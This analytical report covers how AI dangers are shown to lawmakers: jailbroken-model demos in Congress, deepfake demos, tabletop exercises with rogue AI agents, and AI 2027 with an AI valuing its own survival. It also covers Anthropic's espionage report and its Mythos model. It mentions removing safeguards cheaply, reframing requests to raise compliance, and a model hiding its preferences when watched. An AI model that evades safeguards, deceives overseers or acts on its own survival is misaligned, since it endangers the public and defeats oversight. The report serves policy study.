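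It might have helped more to specify in advance what evidence would call for what response. Panjabi recalls that in 2023 a strain of bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi said no, because officials had agreed beforehand to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and the data showed no unusual rise in cases. He wants the same approach for AI. For example, if there were evidence that someone without advanced training had used a model to solve laboratory problems that normally need an expert, new models would be independently tested before release.

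The testimony gave a date by which the government should be ready, but no test result that would oblige it to act. Anthropic and OpenAI already had rules that set levels of biological capability requiring stronger safeguards, and they acted when their models approached those levels in 2025. Congress could have written a similar threshold into law without revealing anything to an attacker, and a new president could not have revoked that law on his first day.

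## What live demonstrations show officials, and what they leave out

In a live demonstration, officials watch an AI system do something dangerous, or operate it themselves. By contrast, when Rocco Casagrande showed test tubes to White House officials in 2023, they could only look at them. A live demonstration can convince someone who has ignored written warnings, but an alarming answer on a screen may be wrong, or no more useful than a web search.

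### The House session of April 2026

On 22 April 2026, members of the House of Representatives met behind closed doors and asked AI models how to carry out attacks. The models' safeguards had been removed, so they no longer refused such requests. The House Homeland Security Committee hosted the session with NCITE, a counterterrorism centre that the Department of Homeland Security funds at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, calls the presenters Homeland Security researchers, but they were NCITE staff and students.

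Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress. He told reporters that it answered "in under three seconds" and gave advice on finding a victim and choosing a place. Gabe Evans, another Republican, said the models had also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, found it extraordinary that most of the tools were so easy to get.

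Garbarino's question shows why live demonstrations work. He chose it himself, so he had little reason to suspect that the presenters had prepared the answer. The danger was personal, since he could have been the victim. He got the answer immediately and could describe the experience to a reporter in a few words. ControlAI's briefers simplify their message so that lawmakers can repeat it, but a lawmaker who has seen a demonstration can tell his own story.

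Pedro Allende, who heads science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security, told NCITE (2026) that typing the question was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". His department funds NCITE's work. No published experiment appears to have compared a demonstration with a written briefing.

A story that is easy to retell can also change. In June, Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) relayed an interview in which Garbarino's three seconds had become thirty. The article also attributed the kidnapping plan to Mythos, although the interview attributed it only to an "unspecified model". Mythos is an Anthropic model that the company had demonstrated to his committee in May, as GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reported. The misattribution matters because a company can withdraw a model that runs on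 its own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded.

The organisers concealed the models' names during the session, and the centre's account, NCITE (2026), describes the questions only in general terms. Reporters received one example from the research, in which a model with safeguards refused to plan an attack on a public celebration and a model without them gave instructions. The secrecy was sensible, but it prevented outside specialists from checking the answers.

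### Demonstrations that officials can judge for themselves

The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, at which Sam Altman testified, opened with a recording that sounded like Senator Richard Blumenthal. He then explained that software trained on his speeches had produced the voice and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Vladimir Putin or a Ukrainian surrender.

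Nobody in the room needed an expert to assess this demonstration, because they had just heard a computer imitate the senator well enough to fool people who knew his voice. The recording showed that such fakes were possible, but not how often they deceive people outside a hearing room.

CivAI, a non-profit founded by two software engineers in 2023, uses officials' own faces and voices in the same way. At a session for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025, it showed fake messages, images and news stories about Josh Lowenthal, a California State Assembly member who had volunteered. Lowenthal called the copies "strikingly accurate", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. Michael Moore, chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, told Pluribus News, "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." He has used CivAI's material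 to train election officials.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held a larger event in the Rayburn House Office Building on 24 February 2025. Researchers from 14 universities showed congressional staffers and Representative Bill Foster tools that faked voices, designed viruses and misrepresented drones' locations. The title of the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* somewhat overstates how new the event was, since about 100 lawmakers, staffers and others had tried out chatbots at a Capitol Hill event a year earlier, according to Axios' *Hackers bring AI security tests to Capitol Hill* (2024).

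At the exhibition, a student group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented two demonstrations that required different amounts of trust. The first was a system that automatically telephoned businesses and held convincing conversations with them. The students pointed out that someone could use it to flood congressional offices with calls from fake constituents, a danger any staffer who answers the phone would understand. The second concerned research in which a model hid its preferences when it detected that people were watching. A staffer could read the model's output but could not tell from it whether the model was deceiving anyone or only producing text that looked deceptive, because that depends on how the researchers designed their experiment.

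MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* lists the remedies proposed with each demonstration. For fake calls, the students proposed watermarks in synthetic voices and better ways to verify callers. For deception, they wanted outside safety audits, international standards, and proof of safety before a company develops a model. The remedies for fake calls follow fairly directly from what the staffers heard, but those for deception would need much more support than one model's behaviour in one experiment.

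### Demonstrations that they cannot

CivAI has also built an application that gets AI models to produce what look like instructions for making biological weapons. By early 2026, CivAI had demonstrated it about two dozen times to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. One of CivAI's founders told News From The States that the group keeps the application from the public to avoid inspiring anyone.

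CivAI describes its evidence as "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". That is fair for a deepfake of the person watching, but a user who gets a biological protocol from a model has proof only that the model produced the text. TIME's reporter, who is not a biologist, could not tell whether the instructions would work. Google said it could not verify them either, because it had not been able to review the research.

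CivAI's founders told TIME that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct". This is useful evidence, and better than most demonstrations offer, but one wrong step can ruin a long procedure. The application also used older models. Anthropic had found in its trials that its model in the demonstration fell below the company's threshold for danger. Both findings could be right, since a model can produce correct steps without helping a beginner enough to carry them out.

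The demonstration was most informative when it contradicted something officials had been told. Senior staff in one congressional office said an AI company's lobbyists had assured them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented such answers. The demonstration refuted that claim unless the lobbyists were speaking only of their newest models, because the answer came from an older one.

### The reply that it is already online

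At a closed Senate forum on 13 September 2023, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology described a test of Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. He said his team had removed its safety controls with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model had then produced instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. Two people familiar with the meeting confirmed the exchange to the *Washington Post*, whose article appeared in the Press Herald.

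Zuckerberg's reply was relevant, since he denied that the model gave any uplift, but it was incomplete. A model that combines scattered information and answers follow-up questions makes that information easier to use. He also did not address Harris's other point, that anyone could cheaply undo Meta's safety work.

A different weakness of Harris's evidence is that the instructions may have been wrong. Amodei had told the Senate two months earlier that AI systems were still unreliable on the difficult steps, and Llama 2 was less capable than the best models of the time. Incorrect instructions would not help an attacker even if nothing like them was online.

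The senators could not settle the matter, because Harris was describing a test his team had run elsewhere and nobody had compared its result with what a search would find. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that members could not ask their own questions during the morning session. One senator present recalled that the exchange caught people's attention and that the meeting then moved on to the next speaker.

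A live demonstration can show officials a model doing something a search engine can't. When NCITE returned to Congress in September 2026, a staffer asked a model whether to go ahead with the attack it had just planned, and it said yes. Samuel Hunter, who leads the centre's research, said in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that this encouragement worried him more than the information did. Someone with doubts can't talk them over with a web page that gives the same instructions. The staffers saw the encouragement, but the demonstration could not show them how often it would push a real person towards violence.

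### What a sound demonstration would add

A presenter could keep the live questions and add evidence on the points that officials cannot judge by watching.

| What the official needs to know | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | Specialists grade it without knowing where it came from |
| Does it add to a search? | Somebody with a search engine gets the same request and the same time |
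| Could a novice use it? | Novices attempt a harmless version of the task, with and without the model |
| How often does the model give such answers? | The presenter reports every attempt, including refusals |
| How common are such models, and who uses them? | Figures on downloads and on known cases of misuse |

The number of attempts matters because presenters naturally show the ones that worked. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 20. Someone who tries 45 times has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, and an official who sees only that answer cannot distinguish this model from one that always complies. An attacker can also try 45 times, so a rate of one in 20 is only partly reassuring, but an official needs to know the rate to judge whether a company's safeguards are improving.

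*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center, reports a pilot study that supplies several of these missing facts. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to keep terrorists from exploiting technology, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. It compared the answers with what a competent person could have found by searching the web for a similar time, and checked the accuracy of answers about the most dangerous weapons. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what a search would have provided.

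The models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. A company that counted those warnings as refusals could report a refusal rate of 72 per cent, so a failure rate is only useful if the presenter defines failure. Changing the reason given for a request, but not its technical content, raised the models' compliance rate from 17 to 42 per cent. A single question from an official may therefore make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

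A single question is more representative when a model has no safeguards. The two such models in the study complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, so Garbarino's experience was probably typical. But according to the article, removing safeguards can also make a model perform worse, which is another reason to have someone check its answers. Grading text also cannot replace a trial with people, though a trial costs far more than an afternoon demonstration on laptops.

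### How common such models are

By May 2026 Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, listed more than 6,000 models whose ability to refuse requests had been removed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. This count is weak evidence of how many people use them. People run these models on their own computers, where the developers cannot see the questions.

Ogles said after the April session that such software was available on "kind of the black market". WYSU, which carried the NPR report, pointed out that the sites offering it are not black markets. The distinction affects the remedy. A legislator who imagines criminals selling models in secret may call for more police work, while one who knows that the models are on well-known public sites can ask what those sites should check or remove, and what developers should test before releasing a model that anyone can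 alter.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those figures do not show how many attacks would have failed without AI. Some known cases involve ordinary chatbots with their safeguards in place. For example, the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. A demonstration limited to models without safeguards could lead officials to overlook such cases.

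### What officials did afterwards

The April session led several members to take a public stance, the second of the six policy steps. They spoke to reporters, and the committee's Republicans published a video. The committee then invited NCITE back on 1 September to show the models to the whole House. Representative Don Bacon, who visited all seven laptop stations, had not known that such models existed.

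The session is harder to connect with legislation. In July, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, but *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the proposal to a real incident. Garbarino had also seen Anthropic's demonstration by then, so even his growing alarm had more than one possible source.

The Center for AI Policy was "confident" that its exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass protective laws. Three months later, the House was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. One afternoon with staffers could hardly have prevented that. Foster, the only member the organisers named, had supported the event from the start.

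Four months after the cloned voice opened Blumenthal's hearing, he and Josh Hawley published an outline for an AI law that would have required developers to label deepfakes. But Blumenthal had chosen to open the hearing that way, so he needed little persuading. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission issued a binding ruling that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice.

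CivAI deliberately recommends no policies, which may help it get meetings with officials of both parties but leaves those officials to work out what to do. Its most concrete result is in Arizona, where Moore gave its demonstration to election officials in all 15 counties. They could immediately apply what they learned, by checking a suspicious call or message before acting on it. TIME's account of the biological demonstrations describes shocked staff but no decision that followed.

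By May 2025, 25 states had laws on deepfakes in elections, and President Trump had signed a federal law against non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI. Demonstrations may have helped these laws pass, but legislators could also cite real victims and had a fairly simple remedy, which was to prohibit particular uses. An official who has watched a model describe a biological weapon has no victims to cite and no such simple remedy. The official has to choose among controls on models, laboratories and DNA sellers, and the demonstration does not show how they compare.

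## How tabletop exercises and scenarios convey AI threats to officials

A tabletop exercise, unlike a live demonstration, requires officials to choose a remedy. Each player takes a role, such as president, defence secretary or head of an AI company, in an invented crisis. A facilitator describes the opening situation, the players argue about it and decide what to do, and the facilitator then gives them new information, usually bad news. The players have to make decisions with incomplete information. At the end they drop their roles and discuss what they got wrong and what they lacked.

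Organisers can do all this without describing a method of attack. People responding to a cyber-attack need to know that the ports have closed and the trains are still running, but they don't need the code that closed the ports. The story gives them a pathway, and they discover possible remedies when they try to use a power or a piece of information and find that the government does not have it. Publishing which targets the players left undefended could still draw an attacker's attention to them.

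### A cyber-attack in two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the RAND Corporation ran four times, starting in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis, and the facilitator played the national security adviser.

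In the first turn, an expert told the players that someone had attacked driverless cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible, and in every session the players' choices depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI system acting alone, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so some looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres.

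The second turn took place a week later in the story. Investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread through the world's networks and taken over factories, and they did not communicate. Any player who had wanted to confront China now needed its cooperation. Players discussed counter-attacks ranging from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The facilitator then asked the players to look back at their first decisions.

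The players kept running into gaps:

| What players wanted to do | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| Respond to the attacker | A quick way to identify who, or what, was responsible |
| Switch off compromised machines | Knowledge of which ones were at risk, and arrangements with the companies that make and run them |
| Protect essential services | A list of what to disconnect first, and backup systems |
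| Coordinate with other governments | Communications the AI agents could not reach, and an existing back channel to China |
| Calm and guide the public | A plan for what to say |

Officials can do much more with this list than with a statement that AI might escape human control. An agency can start listing vulnerable systems without waiting for agreement on how likely the crisis is.

But the exercise can't help anyone judge how likely such an attack is, because in the story it has already happened. A measure is worth taking when p × L × e > C, where p is the likelihood of the attack, L is the loss it would cause, e is the share of that loss the measure might prevent, and C is the measure's cost. Players learn something about e and perhaps about C, but the organisers have set p to 1. The players may also have been less typical of government than the setting suggests. Across the four sessions,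 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that RAND has since run a biological exercise ten times with 119 people. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI caused a pandemic while governments and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. Players had to judge whether AI gave attackers some extra help or changed the danger altogether, and whether to restrict the models or go after particular groups. The capability they most wanted was better disease surveillance and early warning. Like screening DNA orders, this would be worth having even if AI turned out to give attackers little help.

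### How the rules shape the result

The longest-running AI exercise is Intelligence Rising. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes it at an early stage. For two years it was a free role-play in which people chose their own parts and a facilitator decided what their actions achieved. The researchers ran more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. They then wrote rules for eight players: the president and the defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory at Alphabet and at Tencent. In each turn the players negotiate and then act, openly or in secret. They divide a limited supply of AI talent among projects and roll one die for each unit of talent to see whether the research succeeds.

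The lead facilitators later reviewed 43 games, which took almost 200 hours. International agreements kept emerging, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) presented the project as validating fears that runaway competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe technology. This is an overstatement, because the designers made talent scarce and gave the teams conflicting goals to study competition. The games can't show that real governments will race, though they can show what tempts a person in a race.

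The designers are open about wanting to persuade. The *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game began, lists among the game's purposes making transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and business. This is reasonable if officials dismiss a danger only because they can't picture it, but picturing something can make it seem more likely whether or not it is. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the result it had imagined as more probable.

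*AI 2027*, a written scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems speed up their own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that May that he had read it. The forecasters also run an exercise based on the scenario. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes a session with about a dozen people. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace of the forecast whatever the players did. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The dice gave it values that put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

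With a luckier roll, the session might have gone very differently for the same players. An official can therefore learn from one session how a crisis might develop, but not how often it would develop that way. Adler also points out that his plans were probably worse than those of a real superintelligence, so a session in which humanity wins is not very reassuring.

### Exercises for lawmakers and agencies

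The American government held its first exercise on an AI-related security incident in June 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia working out how to share information about a threat. The organisers did not publish the scenario. In January 2025, after a second exercise, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a playbook on how companies and the government should exchange such information. The playbook was a modest result, but it came directly from the exercises and addressed a problem the participants had the power to fix.

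Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios in spring 2025 (CIGI, *AI National Security Scenarios*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held that April at a university symposium in Washington. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June 2026 would require both classified and unclassified exercises on advanced AI.

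On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise for members of two House committees. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), the scenario began in summer 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan, and players could not tell whether it was a bluff, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Meanwhile, suspected Chinese hackers were attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. The organisers asked reporters to leave so members could speak freely.

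In the game described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played China against the lawmakers. Each side distributed tokens among five traditional targets, such as ports, and five related to AI, such as software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The lawmakers spread their defences widely. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, causing delays of three to five days, then attacked the commercial software and services that the military relies on, which the lawmakers had left exposed.

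The scoring partly explains the lesson that an attacker will find whatever is undefended. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the attacker could see the defence first. If the defenders put two tokens on each target, the attacker could win four targets by putting five tokens on each, and the defenders could not keep their losses below four with any other arrangement. The more useful lesson was that protecting a port is not enough if the software that schedules its cargo is open to attack. That points to a specific remedy, and CSIS accordingly recommended that the government map the software and suppliers that a military mobilisation depends on.

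CSIS, which builds games with AI agents, also asked Congress to fund more of them and to renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' side, instead raised the idea of including cyber weapons in arms sales to allies and called for a decisive American lead in AI, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). Before the game, he had told participants that China was three to five months behind. Three days after it, the committee quoted him as saying that China was "no longer months behind us", though an invented crisis could not have given him evidence about China's progress.

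An earlier game was followed by clearer action. In April 2023 the House select committee on China played through a Chinese attack on Taiwan (Knickmeyer, *Lawmakers war-game conflict with China, hoping to deter one*, Associated Press), and the next month it adopted ten recommendations on Taiwan. However, its chairman had wanted to arm Taiwan faster long before the game.

### Dark Winter

The best-documented precedent for these exercises is Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. Twelve people who held or had held senior posts played members of the National Security Council in three meetings that covered two weeks of the scenario, according to *Shining Light on Dark Winter*. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), shows that players received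 briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and television news clips. Journalists were among the observers, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*.

Lakoff explains in *Unprepared* that advocates of biodefence needed to convince officials of a threat that had never materialised and whose likelihood nobody could calculate. In the scenario of their exercise, terrorists had infected 3,000 people in three shopping centres, and the government had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. By the last meeting there were 16,000 cases in 25 states, and the vaccine had run out. The players heard that the fourth generation of infections could bring three million cases and a million deaths.

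Those figures depended on an assumption that each patient would infect ten others. Starting from the same 3,000 people, other rates give very different epidemics:

| People each patient infects | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that nobody could reliably show an average smallpox transmission rate above two, according to Fox News' *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*. The article also cites the last natural case, in 1977, when none of the 12 unvaccinated people who had met the patient face to face fell ill. That is weak evidence because he had the milder form of the disease. British researchers estimated a rate between 3.5 and 6. The organisers of Dark Winter defended their rate of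 ten by pointing to European outbreaks that began in winter, when smallpox spreads more easily. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) traces their premises largely to one epidemic, in Yugoslavia, and criticises them for ignoring the social conditions in which it spread.

A transmission rate of ten might be realistic for the first few patients, before doctors recognise the disease, but it was probably much too high as an average over three generations of infection. When several of the same people helped run another smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, in 2005, they used a rate of three. One of them called this conservative and said the problem was big enough as it was, according to Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*.

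By then Dark Winter had already reached senior policymakers. Nunn described it to a House subcommittee in July 2001, and Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly watched a video of it soon after the September 11 attacks. The government then ordered enough vaccine for every American, and in December 2002 it announced a plan to vaccinate about 10.5 million volunteers in advance. Scientific American reported that the plan relied partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and called Dark Winter the gravest of the scenarios.

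Buying the vaccine made sense at any of the rates in the table, and the government had already ordered 40 million doses before the exercise. Vaccinating healthy people before any attack was harder to justify. The old vaccine killed roughly one or two of every million first-time recipients, so 10.5 million vaccinations might have caused 10 to 20 deaths. The benefit depended heavily on how fast the virus would spread. Only about 40,000 civilians volunteered for vaccination.

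The exercise was only one reason for the plan. Someone had also posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in autumn 2001, and the administration was preparing for war with Iraq, which it suspected of keeping smallpox. But officials who remembered the three million cases were recalling a number the designers had chosen, and the epidemiologists' doubts did not spread with the story. The designers of AI exercises make similar choices when they decide how quickly AI improves or how easily it spreads through a network, and they have no past outbreaks to check those choices against.

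### Films

In June 1983, President Ronald Reagan spent an evening at Camp David watching *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Vessey looked into it and replied a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

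The film prompted the question, but the government's own specialists answered it. One of them, Willis Ware of RAND, had been warning about open computer networks since 1967 and had advised the film's writers. Reagan could also order a review and get a reply within days, whereas a backbencher who sees a frightening film has nobody to ask.

People sometimes overstate what the story about President Biden and a *Mission: Impossible* film shows. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that Biden had watched the film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and that if he had not been worried before, it gave him plenty more to worry about. But Biden had already met the heads of the AI companies in May, before the film came out, and Reed did not credit it with any part of the executive order on AI that Biden signed in October.

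### Whether exercises change beliefs or decisions

Most published evidence concerns whether players enjoyed the exercises. Avin and colleagues report that satisfaction appeared high and that most players were interested in playing again. CSER says it surveys participants before and after a game, but the facilitators' review of 43 games defers the results to a later paper. Adler writes that his session changed how he thinks, but he had already worked on AI safety for years. RAND's reports record what players asked for but not whether their beliefs changed.

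There is better evidence that role-play helps people predict what others will do. Avin and colleagues cite work by Kesten Green and colleagues, who asked people to forecast the decisions in nine real conflicts. Experts told to put themselves in each side's position were right 31 per cent of the time and students 33 per cent, barely better than the 28 per cent expected from guessing. When groups of students acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. But these conflicts were between people, and no one can yet check a role-played AI system against a real one.

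Playing a role can also distort judgement. Avin and colleagues mention research in which people interpreted the same briefing differently depending on their assigned role. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more escalation because they hide the harm to people. The critical studies listed in *Thumb on the scale* (2026) include a 2013 article in which Stephen Downes-Martin warned that the umpires who decide what happens can become the most influential players.

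Even a good exercise may not affect policy. In 1964 the Pentagon ran war games on Vietnam, known as Sigma, in which bombing the North failed to stop the war from growing. Senior officials took part, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, but the bombing began the following year. In 2019 the US health department's Crimson Contagion exercise simulated a flu pandemic that started in China, and it exposed shortages of equipment and confusion over which agency was in charge. When COVID-19 arrived a few months later, nobody with a budget had supplied the missing equipment, and the confusion remained.

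A proper test would compare people who took part in an exercise with similar people who did not. *Phishing Awareness via Game-Based Learning* (2025) describes a very small example, in which 28 people were randomly assigned to play a game about fraudulent e-mails or to join a control group, and then all took the same standardised test. For AI, a third of the participants could play an exercise, a third could read a briefing with the same facts, and the rest could get nothing until the study was over. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the exercise had any effect beyond that of the facts themselves. Researchers would ask about beliefs beforehand, immediately afterwards and six months later, and record who requested a hearing, drafted a clause or changed an agency's plan.

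This would take more sessions than the ten RAND held for its biological exercise. Suppose 30 per cent of the officials who read the briefing took some such step, compared with 50 per cent of those who played. Detecting that difference reliably would require about 93 people in each group if they all decided independently. But people at the same table influence one another, and even a modest tendency to agree would raise the number to nearly 200, or about 17 tables of 12.

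The same study could test for the problem with Dark Winter. Organisers would give half the tables a scenario in which an AI system spreads quickly and the other half a scenario in which it spreads slowly, and tell everyone that the speed is invented. A month later, they would ask the players how fast they think such a system would really spread. If players given the fast scenario gave higher estimates, they would have taken an invented number for evidence.

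## How governments responded to demonstrated cyber capabilities and incidents

In tabletop exercises, officials respond to an invented AI attack. From November 2025, they also had to deal with real attacks and with a company's claim that its newest model had found serious flaws in every major operating system.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws the attention of officials and the public to a problem at the same time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately, and that policy changes when someone joins them during a brief "window". A disaster can open the window, but Kingdon thought disasters were seldom enough alone and usually strengthened a worry people already had.

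Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, used a narrower definition. The event must be sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. Officials and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time, which makes it harder for groups that benefit from existing policy to play down the problem before others hear of it.

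AI incidents often fail Birkland's last condition, that policymakers and the public learn of an event at virtually the same time. The company usually finds out first, tells some officials in private, and then decides when to tell everyone else and how much to reveal. An official may therefore have known for weeks about an event that looks sudden to the public.

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of its model Claude. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified organisations the attackers had targeted, and worked with the authorities. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published on 13 November, attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks,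 chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It reported that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

The report gave a pathway, some evidence and the types of target, but it named no victims and omitted the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same attackers had targeted them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that government cyber agencies routinely publish such traces. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained to CyberScoop that outsiders could do little to validate the report and that the techniques were all already available.

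Anthropic had shared the traces privately with partners, including other AI companies, but this did not help organisations that were not partners. Defenders need this kind of technical detail more than attackers do. Publishing the traces might have helped the attackers work out what to change, but it would hardly have helped anyone else learn how to attack.

On 26 November, 13 days after the publication, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei to testify. Its letter repeated the number of targets, the share of work done by AI and the model's mistakes. On 2 December Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, wrote to the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House.

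Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified in Amodei's place on 17 December. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he estimated that Claude, under one human operator, had done the work of a ten-person team. He agreed that the attackers had used no fundamentally new techniques, which supports part of Beaumont's criticism, but the speed and scale were new. Graham asked for government testing of models, better channels for sharing intelligence about misuse, and more help for defenders.

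Members therefore had a pathway, evidence and three remedies, but LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that nobody proposed concrete legislation at the hearing. Andy Ogles, who chaired it, suggested a bipartisan working group. Even after a real attack by a foreign state, Congress had reached only attention, the first of the six policy steps.

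### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could turn flaws into working attacks. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so the company did not describe them.

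Nobody had used Mythos to attack anyone, but officials moved faster than they had after the espionage report. By 10 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell had warned the heads of banks, according to a Reuters story cited by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026). Japan set up a financial task force two weeks later. At a House roundtable on 16 April, Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

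Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the briefings covered the dangers to essential services and Chinese efforts to copy American models. The briefings were in the same week as the committee's demonstration of models without safeguards, so it is hard to tell which made the stronger impression.

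On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In the letter, which Latta's office published, they asked for a plan to check and fix large numbers of flaws and for early access for trusted defenders. They also asked the government to decide which findings companies could publish, which they should share only with vetted defenders, and which should stay in restricted government channels. They wanted it to identify the software that most other systems depend on, without publishing "a target map for adversaries". The members asked for much more detail than Anthropic had published, but accepted that most of it should not reach the public.

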